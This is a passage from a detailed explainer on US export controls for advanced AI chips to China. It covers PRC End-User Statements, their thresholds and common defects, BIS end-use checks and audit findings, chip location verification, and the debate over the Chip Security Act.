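The caution is understandable, since a seller that refuses every Chinese tenant need not add up TPP across linked sites or worry about presumed knowledge. But the refusals also block rentals the rule permits, such as a Chinese games company using 50 H200s in Singapore. Leon's *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU* reports that rental prices for Nvidia's B300 fell about 7 percent in a month as Asian operators looked for American customers instead. The fall is modest, but it covers only the first weeks. Nvidia has warned its customers that the Remote Access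 Security Act could give Washington broader control over cloud services and expose companies to legal action.

Lawyers for the industry object mainly to the rule's vagueness and its treatment of earlier deals. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects companies to find the section "onerous", and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier data-centre deals "contestable". BIS is taking comments until 19 January on the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that the rule also affects companies that finance data centres abroad.

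ChinaTalk considers the rule a landmark, but doubts that the Commerce Department, which did not write it, will enforce it energetically. It also expects leakage through intermediaries such as Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under criminal investigation. BIS expects only about 100 more licence applications a year. That figure seems low for a rule that covers five new countries and every large overseas data centre with Chinese customers, unless BIS assumes that most operators will drop those customers.

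Beijing responded on 17 November, the day after the announcement and only days before a meeting between Presidents Xi and Trump (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026). China's Ministry of Commerce accused the United States of abusing export controls and interfering in trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries. It promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to the state-run Global Times (*China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The Foreign Ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (Global Times, *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*).

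US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer defended the rule as a way to close off "indirect access" through both smuggling and rentals. BIS says the rule only aligns the treatment of remote computing with existing limits on shipping chips. Neither reply directly addresses the complaint about jurisdiction. When a Chinese company rents from a Malaysian one in Malaysia, the only American element may be the origin of the chips, and the United States claims authority on that basis. Beijing made a similar claim in its rare-earth rules of October 2025, which applied to some goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese material. It has since suspended those rules.

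## Obtaining a PRC End-User Statement

BIS requires a PRC End-User Statement only for goods destined for mainland China. An exporter supplying a Beijing company's Malaysian subsidiary, or a data centre in Johor with Chinese customers, may need a US licence because of those Chinese ties but does not usually need the statement. For buyers on the mainland, the exporter cannot ship until it has the statement from China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), even if BIS has already granted the licence.

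The requirement is in § 748.10 of the EAR, *People's Republic of China (PRC) End-User Statement*. Some forms still use the document's old name, End-User Certificate.

### When an application needs a statement

A licence application for mainland China needs a statement if it includes any of these goods:

- a computer that needs a licence, whatever its value
- other goods that need a licence for a reason on the Commerce Control List, if their total value is more than $50,000
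- cameras under ECCN 6A003 that need a licence, if they are worth more than $5,000

The table applies these limits to orders from a buyer in Shanghai, assuming that each H200 costs $27,000.

| Order | Value that counts | Statement needed? |
|---|---|---|
| One loose H200 | $27,000 | No, unless BIS asks for one |
| Two loose H200s | $54,000 | Yes |
| One loose H200 and $40,000 of cables that need no licence | $27,000 | No, unless BIS asks for one |
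| One loose H200 and $25,000 of test equipment that needs a licence | $52,000 | Yes |
| A server containing one H200 | Any | Yes |

The cables do not count towards the order's value because BIS excludes goods that need no licence. The server needs a statement whatever its price because it is a computer.

It is less clear whether a single GPU on a plug-in card needs a statement. ECCN 4A090 covers electronic assemblies as well as computers, but the rule that requires a statement regardless of value mentions only computers. On a literal reading, one $27,000 card would be below the value limit and would not need a statement. An exporter who wants to avoid a delay would ask BIS first or obtain the statement anyway.

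It is also unclear whether a statement is required for chips that need a licence only because BIS wrote to the manufacturer, as it did with Nvidia's H20. The $50,000 limit applies to goods that need a licence for a reason on the Commerce Control List, and the H20 falls outside 3A090. The rule for computers has no such condition. Read literally, the rules require a statement for a server containing H20s but may not require one for H20s sold separately.

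BIS can remove these doubts in any particular case by requiring a statement for an application that would not otherwise need one. It also forbids exporters to split an order into several applications "solely to avoid" the requirement, so a dealer with an order for two H200s cannot file two applications for $27,000 each. If the same customer orders one GPU in March and another in September, those are two orders, not one that has been split. But a customer that orders one GPU every week is likely to attract questions.

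Section 748.10 does not apply to a sale under licence exception NAC unless BIS tells the exporter to apply for a licence.

### Who asks, who applies and who signs

The American applicant must ask the Chinese importer to get the statement from MOFCOM, because it cannot obtain one itself. BIS advises the applicant to give the importer the description of the goods from the Commerce Control List and, for a new product, a catalogue or technical specifications. A MOFCOM official who receives only an AI server's model number may describe the machine in words that do not match the licence application.

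The importer then applies to MOFCOM. Under § 748.10, an official of Export Control Division I, in the ministry's Department of Mechanic, Electronic and High Technology Industries, must sign the statement and attach MOFCOM's seal. The section lists the division's Beijing address and telephone numbers but refers readers to BIS's website for current details.

If a licence application requires a PRC End-User Statement, the statement must cover every item on the application that needs a licence for a reason on the Commerce Control List, whatever its price. For example, if a Shanghai buyer orders one H200 server and one spare GPU, the statement must cover the spare too, even though the spare would not have needed a statement if ordered alone.

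The exporter can apply to BIS before MOFCOM issues the statement, unless BIS has told it to include the statement, according to eCFR's *Support documents for evaluation of foreign parties in license applications* (§ 748.9). It marks Block 7 of the application form to show that a support document applies, even if the document has not arrived. Block 13 is for the certificate's country and number, according to the form's instructions as CustomsMobile reproduces them. When the statement arrives, the exporter keeps the original or a copy and, if it is in Chinese, attaches an English translation on a separate sheet. A translating service can make the translation, or the applicant can certify one as accurate.

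Applying to both governments at once saves time, but the exporter may get a US licence that it cannot use if MOFCOM takes longer than BIS or refuses to sign.

### The importer's duties under Chinese law

China's rules on these statements are in its regulation on dual-use export controls, in force since 1 December 2024. CISTEC, a Japanese organisation that advises companies on export controls, published a Japanese translation, *中国両用品目輸出管理条例 仮訳* (2024). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English version, *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2026).

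Most of the regulation concerns goods leaving China. Article 37 concerns goods coming in, and it allows MOFCOM to issue an "end-user and end-use statement" to a foreign government when a Chinese importer or end user applies for one. The applicant must:

- provide truthful supporting papers, as MOFCOM requires
- keep the promises it makes when it obtains the statement
- accept supervision and inspection by MOFCOM

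Article 37 leaves the form, the required papers and the promises to MOFCOM. Article 24 requires a foreign company buying controlled goods from China to promise not to change the end use, or pass the goods to anyone else, without MOFCOM's permission. A Chinese buyer of American servers will probably have to make a similar promise.

Article 24 can also mislead readers who search the regulation for "end-user certificate". It describes a document that foreign buyers give Chinese exporters, which American exporters of GPUs do not need.

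The regulation sets no deadline for issuing a statement. It gives MOFCOM 45 working days, about nine weeks, to decide on an application to export goods from China, but that limit does not apply to statements under Article 37. The article provides only that MOFCOM "can" issue a statement, so MOFCOM is not obliged to issue one even if the importer's papers are in order. An exporter should therefore ask the importer to find out the current processing time before agreeing a delivery date.

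An importer or end user that breaks its promises faces a warning, an order to correct the breach and the confiscation of any illegal income. It also faces a fine:

| Value of the illegal business | Fine |
|---|---|
| 500,000 yuan or more (about $74,000) | Three to five times that value |
| Less than 500,000 yuan, or none | 500,000 to 3 million yuan (about $74,000 to $440,000) |

Suppose a company in Hangzhou promises to keep eight H200s for its own use and then sells them for $216,000 (about 1.5 million yuan). If MOFCOM counts the whole sale as illegal business, the fine would be between 4.4 million and 7.3 million yuan ($650,000 to $1.1 million).

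MOFCOM can also refuse to accept the company's applications for new statements for five years. For a company that depends on American computers, this could be worse than the fine, because its suppliers could not ship it any computer that needs a licence. The regulation does not show how often MOFCOM has used these penalties against GPU buyers, and punishing a company for breaking a promise to MOFCOM does not necessarily help the US government find the chips.

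### What the statement must contain

BIS makes the applicant responsible for ensuring that the statement includes:

- the applicant's own name, as applicant, supplier or order party
- the names of the importer and exporter
- the end user and end use
- a description of the goods, with their quantity and value in dollars
- the importer's signature and the date
- the signature of the MOFCOM official and the ministry's seal

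The contract's title and number are optional.

One statement can cover several purchase orders and several products. If the exporter submits more than one application under the same statement, their total quantity should not exceed the quantity on the statement. For example, a statement for 100 H200 servers can support one application for 60 and another for 40. If the customer then wants ten more, it needs a new statement.

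The limit applies to quantities, not dollar values, so a higher server price does not use up the statement faster. However, the applicant must tell BIS promptly if it learns that any fact in the statement has changed.

A PRC End-User Statement has no expiry date and remains valid until the exporter has shipped the quantities listed on it. If BIS refuses a licence application, the exporter can use the unused statement to support a new one. BIS may therefore receive an old statement that describes a project the buyer has since abandoned.

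Nobody may correct, add to or alter a statement after MOFCOM has issued it. If something is wrong, the applicant records the correction on a separate paper and keeps it on file. This is enough to fix a misspelled product name, but an applicant's own note probably cannot raise the quantity or replace the end user, because MOFCOM would not have approved the change.

### Defects to look for

According to CustomsMobile's *Unique Application and Submission Requirements*, applications for the most restricted chips and servers must include a purchase order or an equivalent contract, and BIS generally limits the licence to the quantity in that order. The quantity should therefore be the same in the purchase order, the application and the End-User Statement.

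| Defect | Why it is a problem | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The application is for 120 servers and the statement is for 100 | The application exceeds the quantity MOFCOM approved | Apply for 100, or ask the importer for a statement covering the other 20 |
| The statement names a Hong Kong distributor as supplier and omits the American applicant | The applicant's name must appear | Ask for a new statement |
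| The statement lists the servers but not the spare GPUs | It must cover every item that needs a licence for a reason on the Commerce Control List | Ask for a statement that covers the spares |
| A provincial commerce department has stamped the document, but MOFCOM has not | BIS requires MOFCOM's signature and seal | Ask the importer to go to MOFCOM |
| The importer has changed a model number by hand | Nobody may alter the document | Ask for a clean copy or a replacement |
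| The statement arrives after the application and names a second end user | It does not extend the licence to that user | Tell BIS and apply to add the user |

A provincial stamp is an easy mistake to make, because MOFCOM can delegate some export-control work to provincial departments.

The most serious defect is a mismatch between the statement and the application or licence. Under § 748.9, a support document that arrives later cannot widen either one. If the licence names a Shanghai cloud company and the statement adds its sister company in Chengdu, the exporter may deliver only to the Shanghai company. The applicant must also disclose anything it knows about the end user or end use that contradicts the statement, such as the buyer's plan to resell the servers, even if the statement carries a MOFCOM seal.

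### Exceptions and waivers

Section 748.9(c) exempts some applications from the requirement. The exceptions that could affect GPUs and servers are:

- **Demonstrations and tests.** An exporter that lends an H200 server to a trade fair in Shanghai needs a licence but no statement, provided the loan is temporary.
- **Foreign governments other than China's.** This would cover a server for the French embassy in Beijing. A Chinese government agency still needs a statement.
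- **US government agencies.** If a private company is also a party to the purchase, BIS may still require a document from that company.
- **Software and technology.** Licences for chip designs or controlled programs do not need a statement.
- **Encryption products under ECCNs 5A002, 5A004 and 5B002.**

The exception for encryption products appears to be aimed at ordinary encryption equipment, but on a literal reading it also covers AI servers classified under 5A002.z. An application for one of these servers would then need no statement, while an application for an otherwise similar server under 4A090.a does. BIS can ask for a support document with any licence application, however, so an exporter of a 5A002.z server may still be asked for one.

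BIS can also waive the requirement when an applicant cannot meet it because of circumstances beyond its control. The procedure is in § 748.14 (eCFR, *Granting of exceptions to the support documentation requirements*). Section 748.9 still refers to § 748.13 for it, but BIS moved the procedure in January 2017, and § 748.13 now covers Hong Kong.

The applicant submits the waiver request with the licence application and explains its reasons in Block 24. If BIS grants the licence, the applicant can treat that as approval of the waiver too. One request can cover several transactions if the reason is ongoing, and BIS may attach conditions or an end date.

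An exporter could ask BIS for a waiver if MOFCOM did not respond. The lack of a response would be beyond the exporter's control, but BIS will not grant a waiver that conflicts with the aims of US export controls. To grant one for a large order of AI chips, BIS would have to be willing to let them go to a buyer the Chinese government had not vouched for.

### Replacement parts

For repairs, the buyer can sometimes sign its own statement instead of going to MOFCOM. eCFR's *Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser* (§ 748.11) allows this for replacement parts and components worth $75,000 or less that will service goods exported earlier. The ultimate consignee is the party abroad that finally receives the goods.

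At $27,000 each, the number of GPUs that have failed determines which document the exporter needs:

| Replacement GPUs | Value | Document |
|---|---|---|
| One | $27,000 | None, unless BIS asks for one |
| Two | $54,000 | Consignee and purchaser's statement, or a PRC End-User Statement |
| Three | $81,000 | PRC End-User Statement |

A replacement server does not qualify, because it is a complete computer and not a part.

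The consignee and purchaser can complete Form BIS-711 together. If they are separate companies and use company letterhead instead, each must write and sign its own statement. The signer must have personal knowledge of the facts, authority to bind the company and the power to control what happens to the goods. A sales agent cannot sign on the company's behalf.

Unlike MOFCOM's document, this statement has time limits. The exporter must submit the first application within a year of the signature and any later ones within four years. If the statement contains a mistake, the company has to sign a new one, because a separate correction note is not enough.

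### Hong Kong

BIS does not require a PRC End-User Statement for goods going to Hong Kong, even though its *Removal of Hong Kong as a Separate Destination* (2020) ended the city's separate treatment in the licensing rules. The law firm Steptoe explains that some differences in paperwork remained because Hong Kong kept its own customs and export control system.

For some goods, the exporter must obtain a Hong Kong document instead. eCFR's *Hong Kong import and export licenses* (§ 748.13) requires either a copy of the buyer's Hong Kong import licence or a written statement from the Hong Kong government that the buyer does not need one. The exporter must have the document before shipping, but not before applying to BIS, which does not use it to judge the application.

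The Hong Kong document requirement in § 748.13 applies only to goods that BIS controls for national security, missile technology, chemical and biological weapons, or certain nuclear reasons. BIS controls AI chips mainly for regional stability, so an H200 under 3A090 does not need the document unless one of the first four reasons also applies. The buyer may still need an import licence under Hong Kong's own law, which the International Trade Administration's *Hong Kong Country Commercial Guide* describes as a separate system of controls on strategic goods.

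An H200 server bound for Shenzhen needs a signed statement from the Chinese government, while the same server bound for Hong Kong may need no government document from the buyer's side. This gives a dishonest buyer a reason to name Hong Kong as the destination. If the server will go on to Shenzhen, the exporter needs the statement because the destination is mainland China, even if a Hong Kong company places the order.

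BIS has published questions to help exporters spot such orders, including whether the buyer has a physical office in Hong Kong. It warns that a request to ship to a logistics company probably means the goods are going somewhere else. It also warns against shipping to secretarial firms, which handle paperwork for companies that may have no staff in the city.

The document requirements are less certain for Macau. The EAR list it separately from China, and § 748.10 does not mention it, so an exporter with a buyer there should ask BIS which documents it requires.

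### Changes since January 2025

The date on BIS's online copy of § 748.10, 6 January 2025, appears to refer to the web page rather than to an amendment. The amendments listed under the section end in December 2020, when BIS changed the treatment of Hong Kong. BIS's *Applications (classification, Advisory, and License) and Documentation* had the same list in its May 2026 text, although BIS had amended other sections of that part in January and September 2025. The thresholds, the MOFCOM office and the rules on reuse were also unchanged.

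The November 2026 rule is newer than that text, so an exporter applying in December should first check the current version of § 748.10. If BIS extends the requirement to more goods, applicants have 45 days from the effective date before their applications must comply. During that time, BIS can ask for other evidence of who will receive the goods and how they will use them, such as orders, letters of credit and correspondence with the buyer.

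## What an End-User Statement shows and how use is checked

When MOFCOM signs a PRC End-User Statement, it confirms that a Chinese importer has told the Chinese government who will use the goods and for what. The signature also gives US officials a basis for visiting that user, and this second function explains most of the requirement's history. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed widening the requirement in 2006, a commenter called it a barrier to trade. BIS replied in *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007) that the requirement "stems from the Chinese determination" that US officials need statements for end-use checks.

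The statement is useful but not conclusive evidence that the end user exists. An importer that invents a company has to deceive MOFCOM, which can fine it, and this should discourage small frauds. But BIS receives only the signed statement and has to trust MOFCOM's enquiries. A visit is a better test, because an officer can see whether there is a data centre at the address.

### How the statement became tied to visits

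US officials had trouble getting into Chinese sites long before AI chips became a concern. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced its hundredth check in China while Norman Mineta was Commerce Secretary, a post he held until January 2001. It said that reaching an agreement on visits had taken more than 15 years. Most of the checks were on high-performance computers.

Chinese officials continued to frustrate the Commerce Department's teams for years after the early agreement, according to *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says* (2004). In April 2004, a Chinese vice minister of commerce and Kenneth Juster, the US Under Secretary of Commerce, exchanged letters that set out new procedures. By October, Juster was telling reporters that visits had become more routine.

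According to GAO, the US government classified this end-use visit understanding, so outsiders cannot check how much notice American officials must give or on what grounds Beijing may refuse a visit. One senior lawmaker objected that the understanding keeps BIS from making checks on its own terms and schedule, and wanted the Commerce Department to renegotiate it or else restrict exports to China further, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Control Reforms Sought by Key Lawmaker*.

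At first the understanding covered more goods than the certificate requirement did. Exporters needed a Chinese certificate only for computers and for goods that BIS controlled for national security reasons. In the Federal Register (2006), BIS proposed requiring one for everything on the Commerce Control List that needed a licence for China and was worth more than $5,000, so that it could also visit the buyers of other sensitive goods. In 2005 BIS licensed about $2.4 billion of exports to China and refused $12.5 million, about half a percent of the total, so it depended heavily on checking afterwards whether buyers had kept their promises.

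BIS received 57 comments on the whole proposal, totalling more than 1,000 pages. Exporters said that MOFCOM was already slow and lacked the staff for more requests, that the United States had too few officials in China to make more visits, and that Chinese customers would turn to non-US suppliers. One commenter thought American companies might have to spend more on preventing bribery because MOFCOM gave inconsistent information about how it issued the documents. BIS said it had no concrete evidence to judge that concern.

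BIS conceded the point about volume and raised the threshold to $50,000 so that exporters would still obtain about 500 to 600 certificates a year. The final rule, in force from 19 June 2007, therefore let US officials visit buyers of a wider range of goods, without adding many visits. The wider range matters for AI chips because BIS controls them mainly for regional stability, and under the older rule an order for loose H200s would probably not have needed a Chinese document.

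The same rule renamed the End-User Certificate an End-User Statement, to match MOFCOM's own term. The current text of § 748.10 comes from a March 2015 rule, so readers sometimes misdate the new name to that month. The 2015 rule kept the Chinese statement but abolished the government import certificates that BIS had required for many sales to friendly countries since the Cold War. BIS had argued in *Proposed Revisions to the Support Document Requirements of the Export Administration Regulations* (2014) that these certificates did little good because they did not state the actual end use, and that a foreign government's confirmation of delivery gave less assurance than a check by US officials.

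A commenter argued to BIS that a foreign government that issues an import certificate takes responsibility for what happens to the goods. BIS answered in the Federal Register (2015) that the certificate only notifies that government of a planned import, and that under US law the exporter must comply with any rules on later shipments. MOFCOM's statement contains more information than those certificates did, but it does not guarantee what happens to the goods either.

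GAO found in 2008 that the visits depended closely on the statement. BIS had created a "validated end-user" scheme, which let approved Chinese companies receive certain goods without individual licences if they accepted on-site reviews. FreightWaves' *GAO calls on Commerce to suspend VEU program* reports that BIS had no agreement with Beijing on these reviews, so it relied on the 2004 understanding. That understanding required End-User Statements, which the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary. GAO recommended suspending the scheme, but the Commerce Department disagreed.

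If the understanding still works this way, BIS has a weaker claim to a visit when a sale needs no statement, such as a shipment of RTX 5090 cards under licence exception NAC. The Commerce Department says its officers can check any shipment under the EAR, including those that need no licence, but an officer in China also needs Chinese cooperation.

### What a truthful statement leaves out

Suppose MOFCOM signs a statement for a Shanghai cloud company buying 100 H200 servers to provide commercial cloud services, and everything in the statement is true on the day of signing.

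A year later the company sells 40 of the servers to an institute in Chengdu. It needs a US licence for that transfer, and it has probably broken a promise to MOFCOM. But the statement has no further role once the exporter has shipped the listed quantity, and § 748.10 does not require anyone to confirm later that the servers are still in Shanghai. The exporter keeps the statement on file as a record of the original sale.

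Another gap is that BIS requires the statement to name the importer, exporter and end user, but not the end user's shareholders. If the end user is a cloud company that a weapons manufacturer controls through two holding companies, MOFCOM can sign a complete statement that mentions neither the manufacturer nor the holding companies. The exporter has to discover the connection itself, and military-civil fusion makes that harder.

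Renting is even harder to record on a form. The cloud company's customers never take delivery of the GPUs, so a missile design bureau that rents 300 of them through a reseller does not appear as importer or end user. "Commercial cloud services" may still fairly describe the business as a whole.

The company could also do military work itself, for example by training a shopping assistant during the day and a system that recognises ships in satellite images at night. The servers, the address and the owner would stay the same. BIS treats the military job as a prohibited use if the supplier knows about it, but a supplier that relies on the statement will not know about the job.

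The last difficulty is that the United States restricts these chips because it fears their use by China's armed forces, yet it asks the Chinese government to certify that the use is civilian. MOFCOM, a trade ministry, has reason to be careful, because Chinese importers would suffer if BIS stopped believing its statements. Its interests are close to those of BIS when a trader uses a false company name to obtain chips for resale, because the trader is deceiving both governments. They are furthest apart when another part of the Chinese state wants the chips, since an official who knew of a military project would have little reason to disclose it to Washington. The statement is therefore much better evidence against private fraud than against military use, which the controls are mainly meant to prevent.

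### What happens on a visit

BIS carries out checks before granting a licence, to establish that the buyer is genuine, and after delivery, to find out what became of the goods. The Commerce Department's inspector general, an internal auditor, describes the procedure in Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), published in May. A specialist in Washington searches shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky transactions and proposes a check. BIS then notifies the foreign government, the company or both. An export control officer, usually based at a US embassy or consulate, visits the site, collects evidence and recommends one of three ratings:

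- **Favourable**: the end user is following the licence and the regulations.
- **Unfavourable**: there are signs of a violation, such as goods that have gone to somebody else.
- **Unverified**: the officer could not complete the check, for example because the company had vanished or would not open its doors.

After an unfavourable or unverified rating, the specialist must add the parties to an internal watch list. The specialist must also open an investigative lead if the rating is unfavourable, or nominate the parties for the Unverified List, which BIS publishes, if it is unverified.

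An officer who finds only 60 of the 100 servers at the Shanghai company has discovered the resale. With advance notice, a dishonest company might borrow similar machines for the day, but an officer could catch that by comparing serial numbers with the exporter's records. A visit is much less likely to reveal rentals or military work, because an officer cannot tell from looking at a server whose programs it ran last month.

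### How often BIS checks in China

In June, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General published a separate audit of checks made after delivery, *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026). It covers mainland China and Hong Kong for five US fiscal years, each starting on 1 October of the previous calendar year.

| Fiscal year | Exports | Checks after delivery | Exports per check |
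|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | 18,600 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | 24,600 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | 32,600 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | 8,000 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | 10,300 |
| Total | 9,349,553 | 642 | 14,600 |

The ratio in the last column makes BIS's checks seem less extensive than they are, because most exports to China need no licence and many, such as soybeans, give BIS no reason to check them. Comparing the checks with the number of End-User Statements is fairer. If exporters still obtained 500 to 600 statements a year, as they did before 2007, the average of 128 checks a year would cover roughly one buyer in four, provided BIS checked no other sales. The figures leave out checks before licensing, and the public version of the audit does not show how many of the 642 checks involved GPUs.

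The auditors found that BIS had left 99 of the 642 checks open in its records, and its officers had never carried out 23 of those. The goods in those 23 cases were worth only about $1.75 million in total, roughly the price of 65 H200s. The delays in the other 76 are more worrying. BIS's guidance gives specialists 10 days to submit a favourable result and 5 days for any other, but half of the 76 had stayed open for more than a year. In 13 cases BIS had not added Chinese parties with bad results to its watch list, and in 5 it had not opened a lead. Until it did, those companies could apply to buy more American goods without the extra scrutiny that a failed check should bring. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors, partly because the case system cannot alert anyone to an overdue check.

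BIS accepted both recommendations from the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, which called for better supervision and regular reports to senior officials. It rejected the conclusion that its enforcement in China was inadequate, saying that visits are only one part of that enforcement, and blamed weaknesses inherited from the previous administration. The Inspector General's office replied that visits are BIS's main way of confirming that goods have not been diverted. BIS does also have investigators and informants, but neither can easily replace an on-site count of the servers.

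The May audit suggests that BIS also chooses its visits unsystematically. It examined checks related to Russia and Belarus, which the same office runs on the same computer system. Most of the specialists interviewed did not know or use the official targeting guidelines. One searched for shipments up to a year old and another went back five years. None had made a risk assessment, and all were searching millions of records largely by hand. Of 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, officers rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified. The unverified checks, about one in seven, left BIS unable to say what had happened to the goods.

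BIS has few export control officers to send. They work from seven overseas locations, including Beijing. A US Senate report counted 11 of them worldwide, according to 3DTested's *US Senate finds Commerce Department's efforts to enact bans and sanction inadequate*, which also describes a severe shortage of Chinese speakers.

### When China blocks a check

Before October 2022, Beijing could delay a visit with little consequence for the Chinese company concerned. BIS changed this with a policy adopted on 7 October 2022, the day it announced the first chip controls. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS adds a company to the Unverified List if the host government's inaction has prevented a check for 60 days after the request. If the government still does not cooperate, BIS begins a further 60-day process for adding the company to the Entity List. A company whose check BIS requested on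 1 March could be on the Unverified List by 30 April and face the Entity List from 29 June.

The Unverified List is much milder than the Entity List, whose restrictions usually reach everything subject to the EAR. Exporters may not use licence exceptions to ship to a company on the Unverified List, so a listed Shenzhen workstation maker could no longer buy RTX 5090 cards under NAC. Before shipping goods that need no licence, the exporter must obtain a signed undertaking from the listed company, which is separate from MOFCOM's statement. Listing changes less for a buyer of H200s, which need a licence anyway, although BIS is likely to examine the application more closely.

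Listing puts pressure on the company, in the hope that it will urge its own government to let the officers in. A company can lose its American suppliers this way without having done anything wrong, merely because an official in Beijing did not arrange a visit. BIS can answer that a licence depends on its confidence in the buyer, which it cannot have if it may not visit. A bigger weakness is that Beijing could accept the loss. If it cared more about hiding a site than about the company's access to American goods, it would keep refusing visits, and BIS would have listed the company without learning where the chips went.

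The number of checks rose almost fourfold between fiscal 2022 and fiscal 2023, and the policy took effect in the first week of fiscal 2023. This is consistent with Beijing having decided to cooperate. But China also lifted most of its pandemic travel restrictions that fiscal year, which would have made visits easier under any policy. A count of refused visits would be the best way to separate the two explanations, but the public version of the June audit does not include one.

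On the day it adopted the policy, BIS added 31 Chinese organisations to the Unverified List and removed nine others. The process depends on staff recording each failed check and nominating the company, so the lapses the auditors found would also weaken this threat.

### Checks that sellers can make themselves

Before shipping, a seller can investigate matters that the End-User Statement omits. The US government publishes guidance on knowing one's customer, a list of warning signs, and a Consolidated Screening List that combines the restricted-party lists of the Commerce, State and Treasury Departments. In Corporate Compliance Insights' *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight*, a former inspector general advises exporters to look beyond the immediate customer to its owners, related companies, military or government affiliations and, where appropriate, the users further down the chain.

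This screening could reveal the weapons manufacturer behind the Shanghai cloud company. The resale to Chengdu happens after the seller has been paid, so screening is unlikely to expose it unless the seller keeps asking questions. Screening also relies on company records that a determined buyer can falsify, and on the diligence of a business that loses a sale whenever it finds a problem.

Sellers can also send their own inspectors. Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would visit customers' sites after delivery to check that chips were still where it had authorised them to be, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. A large seller can afford more visits than BIS can, and the sales contract can give it the right to make them without any agreement between governments. Inside China, however, the seller would probably still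 need the authorities to tolerate the visits. When BIS proposed the validated end-user scheme, some commenters predicted that Beijing would discourage companies from accepting on-site reviews. A company that audits its own best customers also has a conflict of interest, so BIS would need access to the results.

### Finding a chip by timing its replies

Chip location verification checks where a chip is without a visit. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the best-known method. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a message to a chip, and the chip signs its reply with a cryptographic key that identifies it. The server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so the chip can be at most about 100 kilometres away for each millisecond of the round trip.

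Suppose an H200 is meant to be in Johor, and a landmark server in nearby Singapore receives the chip's reply 2 milliseconds after contacting it. The chip must be within 200 kilometres of the server, so it cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, from which a reply would take at least 26 milliseconds. A dishonest operator can make a nearby chip look distant by delaying its reply, but cannot make a distant chip look nearby, because the signal cannot be sped up. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip may be in China, or the network in Johor may be slow.

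An unplugged chip does not reply. Under a rule that required regular contact, the missing reply would be a reason for a visit, although the chip might only be broken or in storage.

Location verification works well for chips that should be outside China, which are the ones usually smuggled, but it is much less useful for chips that BIS has licensed for China. A reply that reaches Taipei in 10 milliseconds shows that a chip is within 1,000 kilometres, an area that includes Shanghai, Hangzhou and Shenzhen. Landmark servers inside China could narrow this down, but someone would have to prevent tampering with them. Even a precise location would not show who owned the company at that address, who was renting the chip or what it was computing. Location verification therefore cannot replace the End-User Statement, which covers only authorised sales to the mainland.

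### Nvidia's objections and the Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton and a bipartisan group in the House of Representatives introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would make the Commerce Department require some way of confirming where advanced chips are after export, though not necessarily a signal from the chip. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a substitute text from that July, would also have accepted periodic on-site audits, or certificates from American-headquartered companies that all their chips were accounted for.

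Nvidia's best-known objection is that chips should contain "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that a compulsory location feature would give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips. Supporters reply, in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, that the bill expressly does not require a kill switch or a feature that stops a chip from working outside a set area. That answers the complaint about kill switches but not the one about vulnerabilities, since any software that responds to outside messages can contain mistakes. The seriousness of the risk depends on the design, which the bill leaves open.

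In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, also objected that the requirements were new, untested and possibly unworkable, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that they could comply. Nvidia has not confirmed this. The technical objection is hard to sustain because in December 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that can show which country a chip is in. An Nvidia official told the press that the method measures communication delays with servers that Nvidia runs, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Infobae also reports that the Georgetown research centre CSET concluded in September 2026 that signals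 from the chip would be cheaper than the bill's other options.

Nvidia has also argued that a tracking rule would achieve little. In October 2026 it called the known diversion of controlled products insignificant beside the computing capacity China already has. But the known cases are only those that investigators found without tracking, which weakens the argument. These objections also reflect a commercial worry, as Beijing's public suspicion of the H20 had already shown.

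On 30 November 2026 Nvidia partly conceded, saying it would require some overseas cloud companies that specialise in AI to run Fleet Intelligence so that the Commerce Department could audit which chips they had and where. CBS News reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. The requirement is narrower than the bill's because it applies only to selected customers, and Nvidia can change it at any time.

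The bill has come close to passing as part of the annual defence authorisation act, which Congress has approved every year for decades. It gained momentum in November, when Nvidia's dealings with the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed came under scrutiny. In June 2026 an amendment by Huizenga (2026), the bill's Republican sponsor in the House, would have started with an official assessment of possible mechanisms and incentives for companies to adopt them. By mid-July, senators were preparing to add the bill to their version of the act (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, promised to work to keep the Senate's chip provisions (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026).

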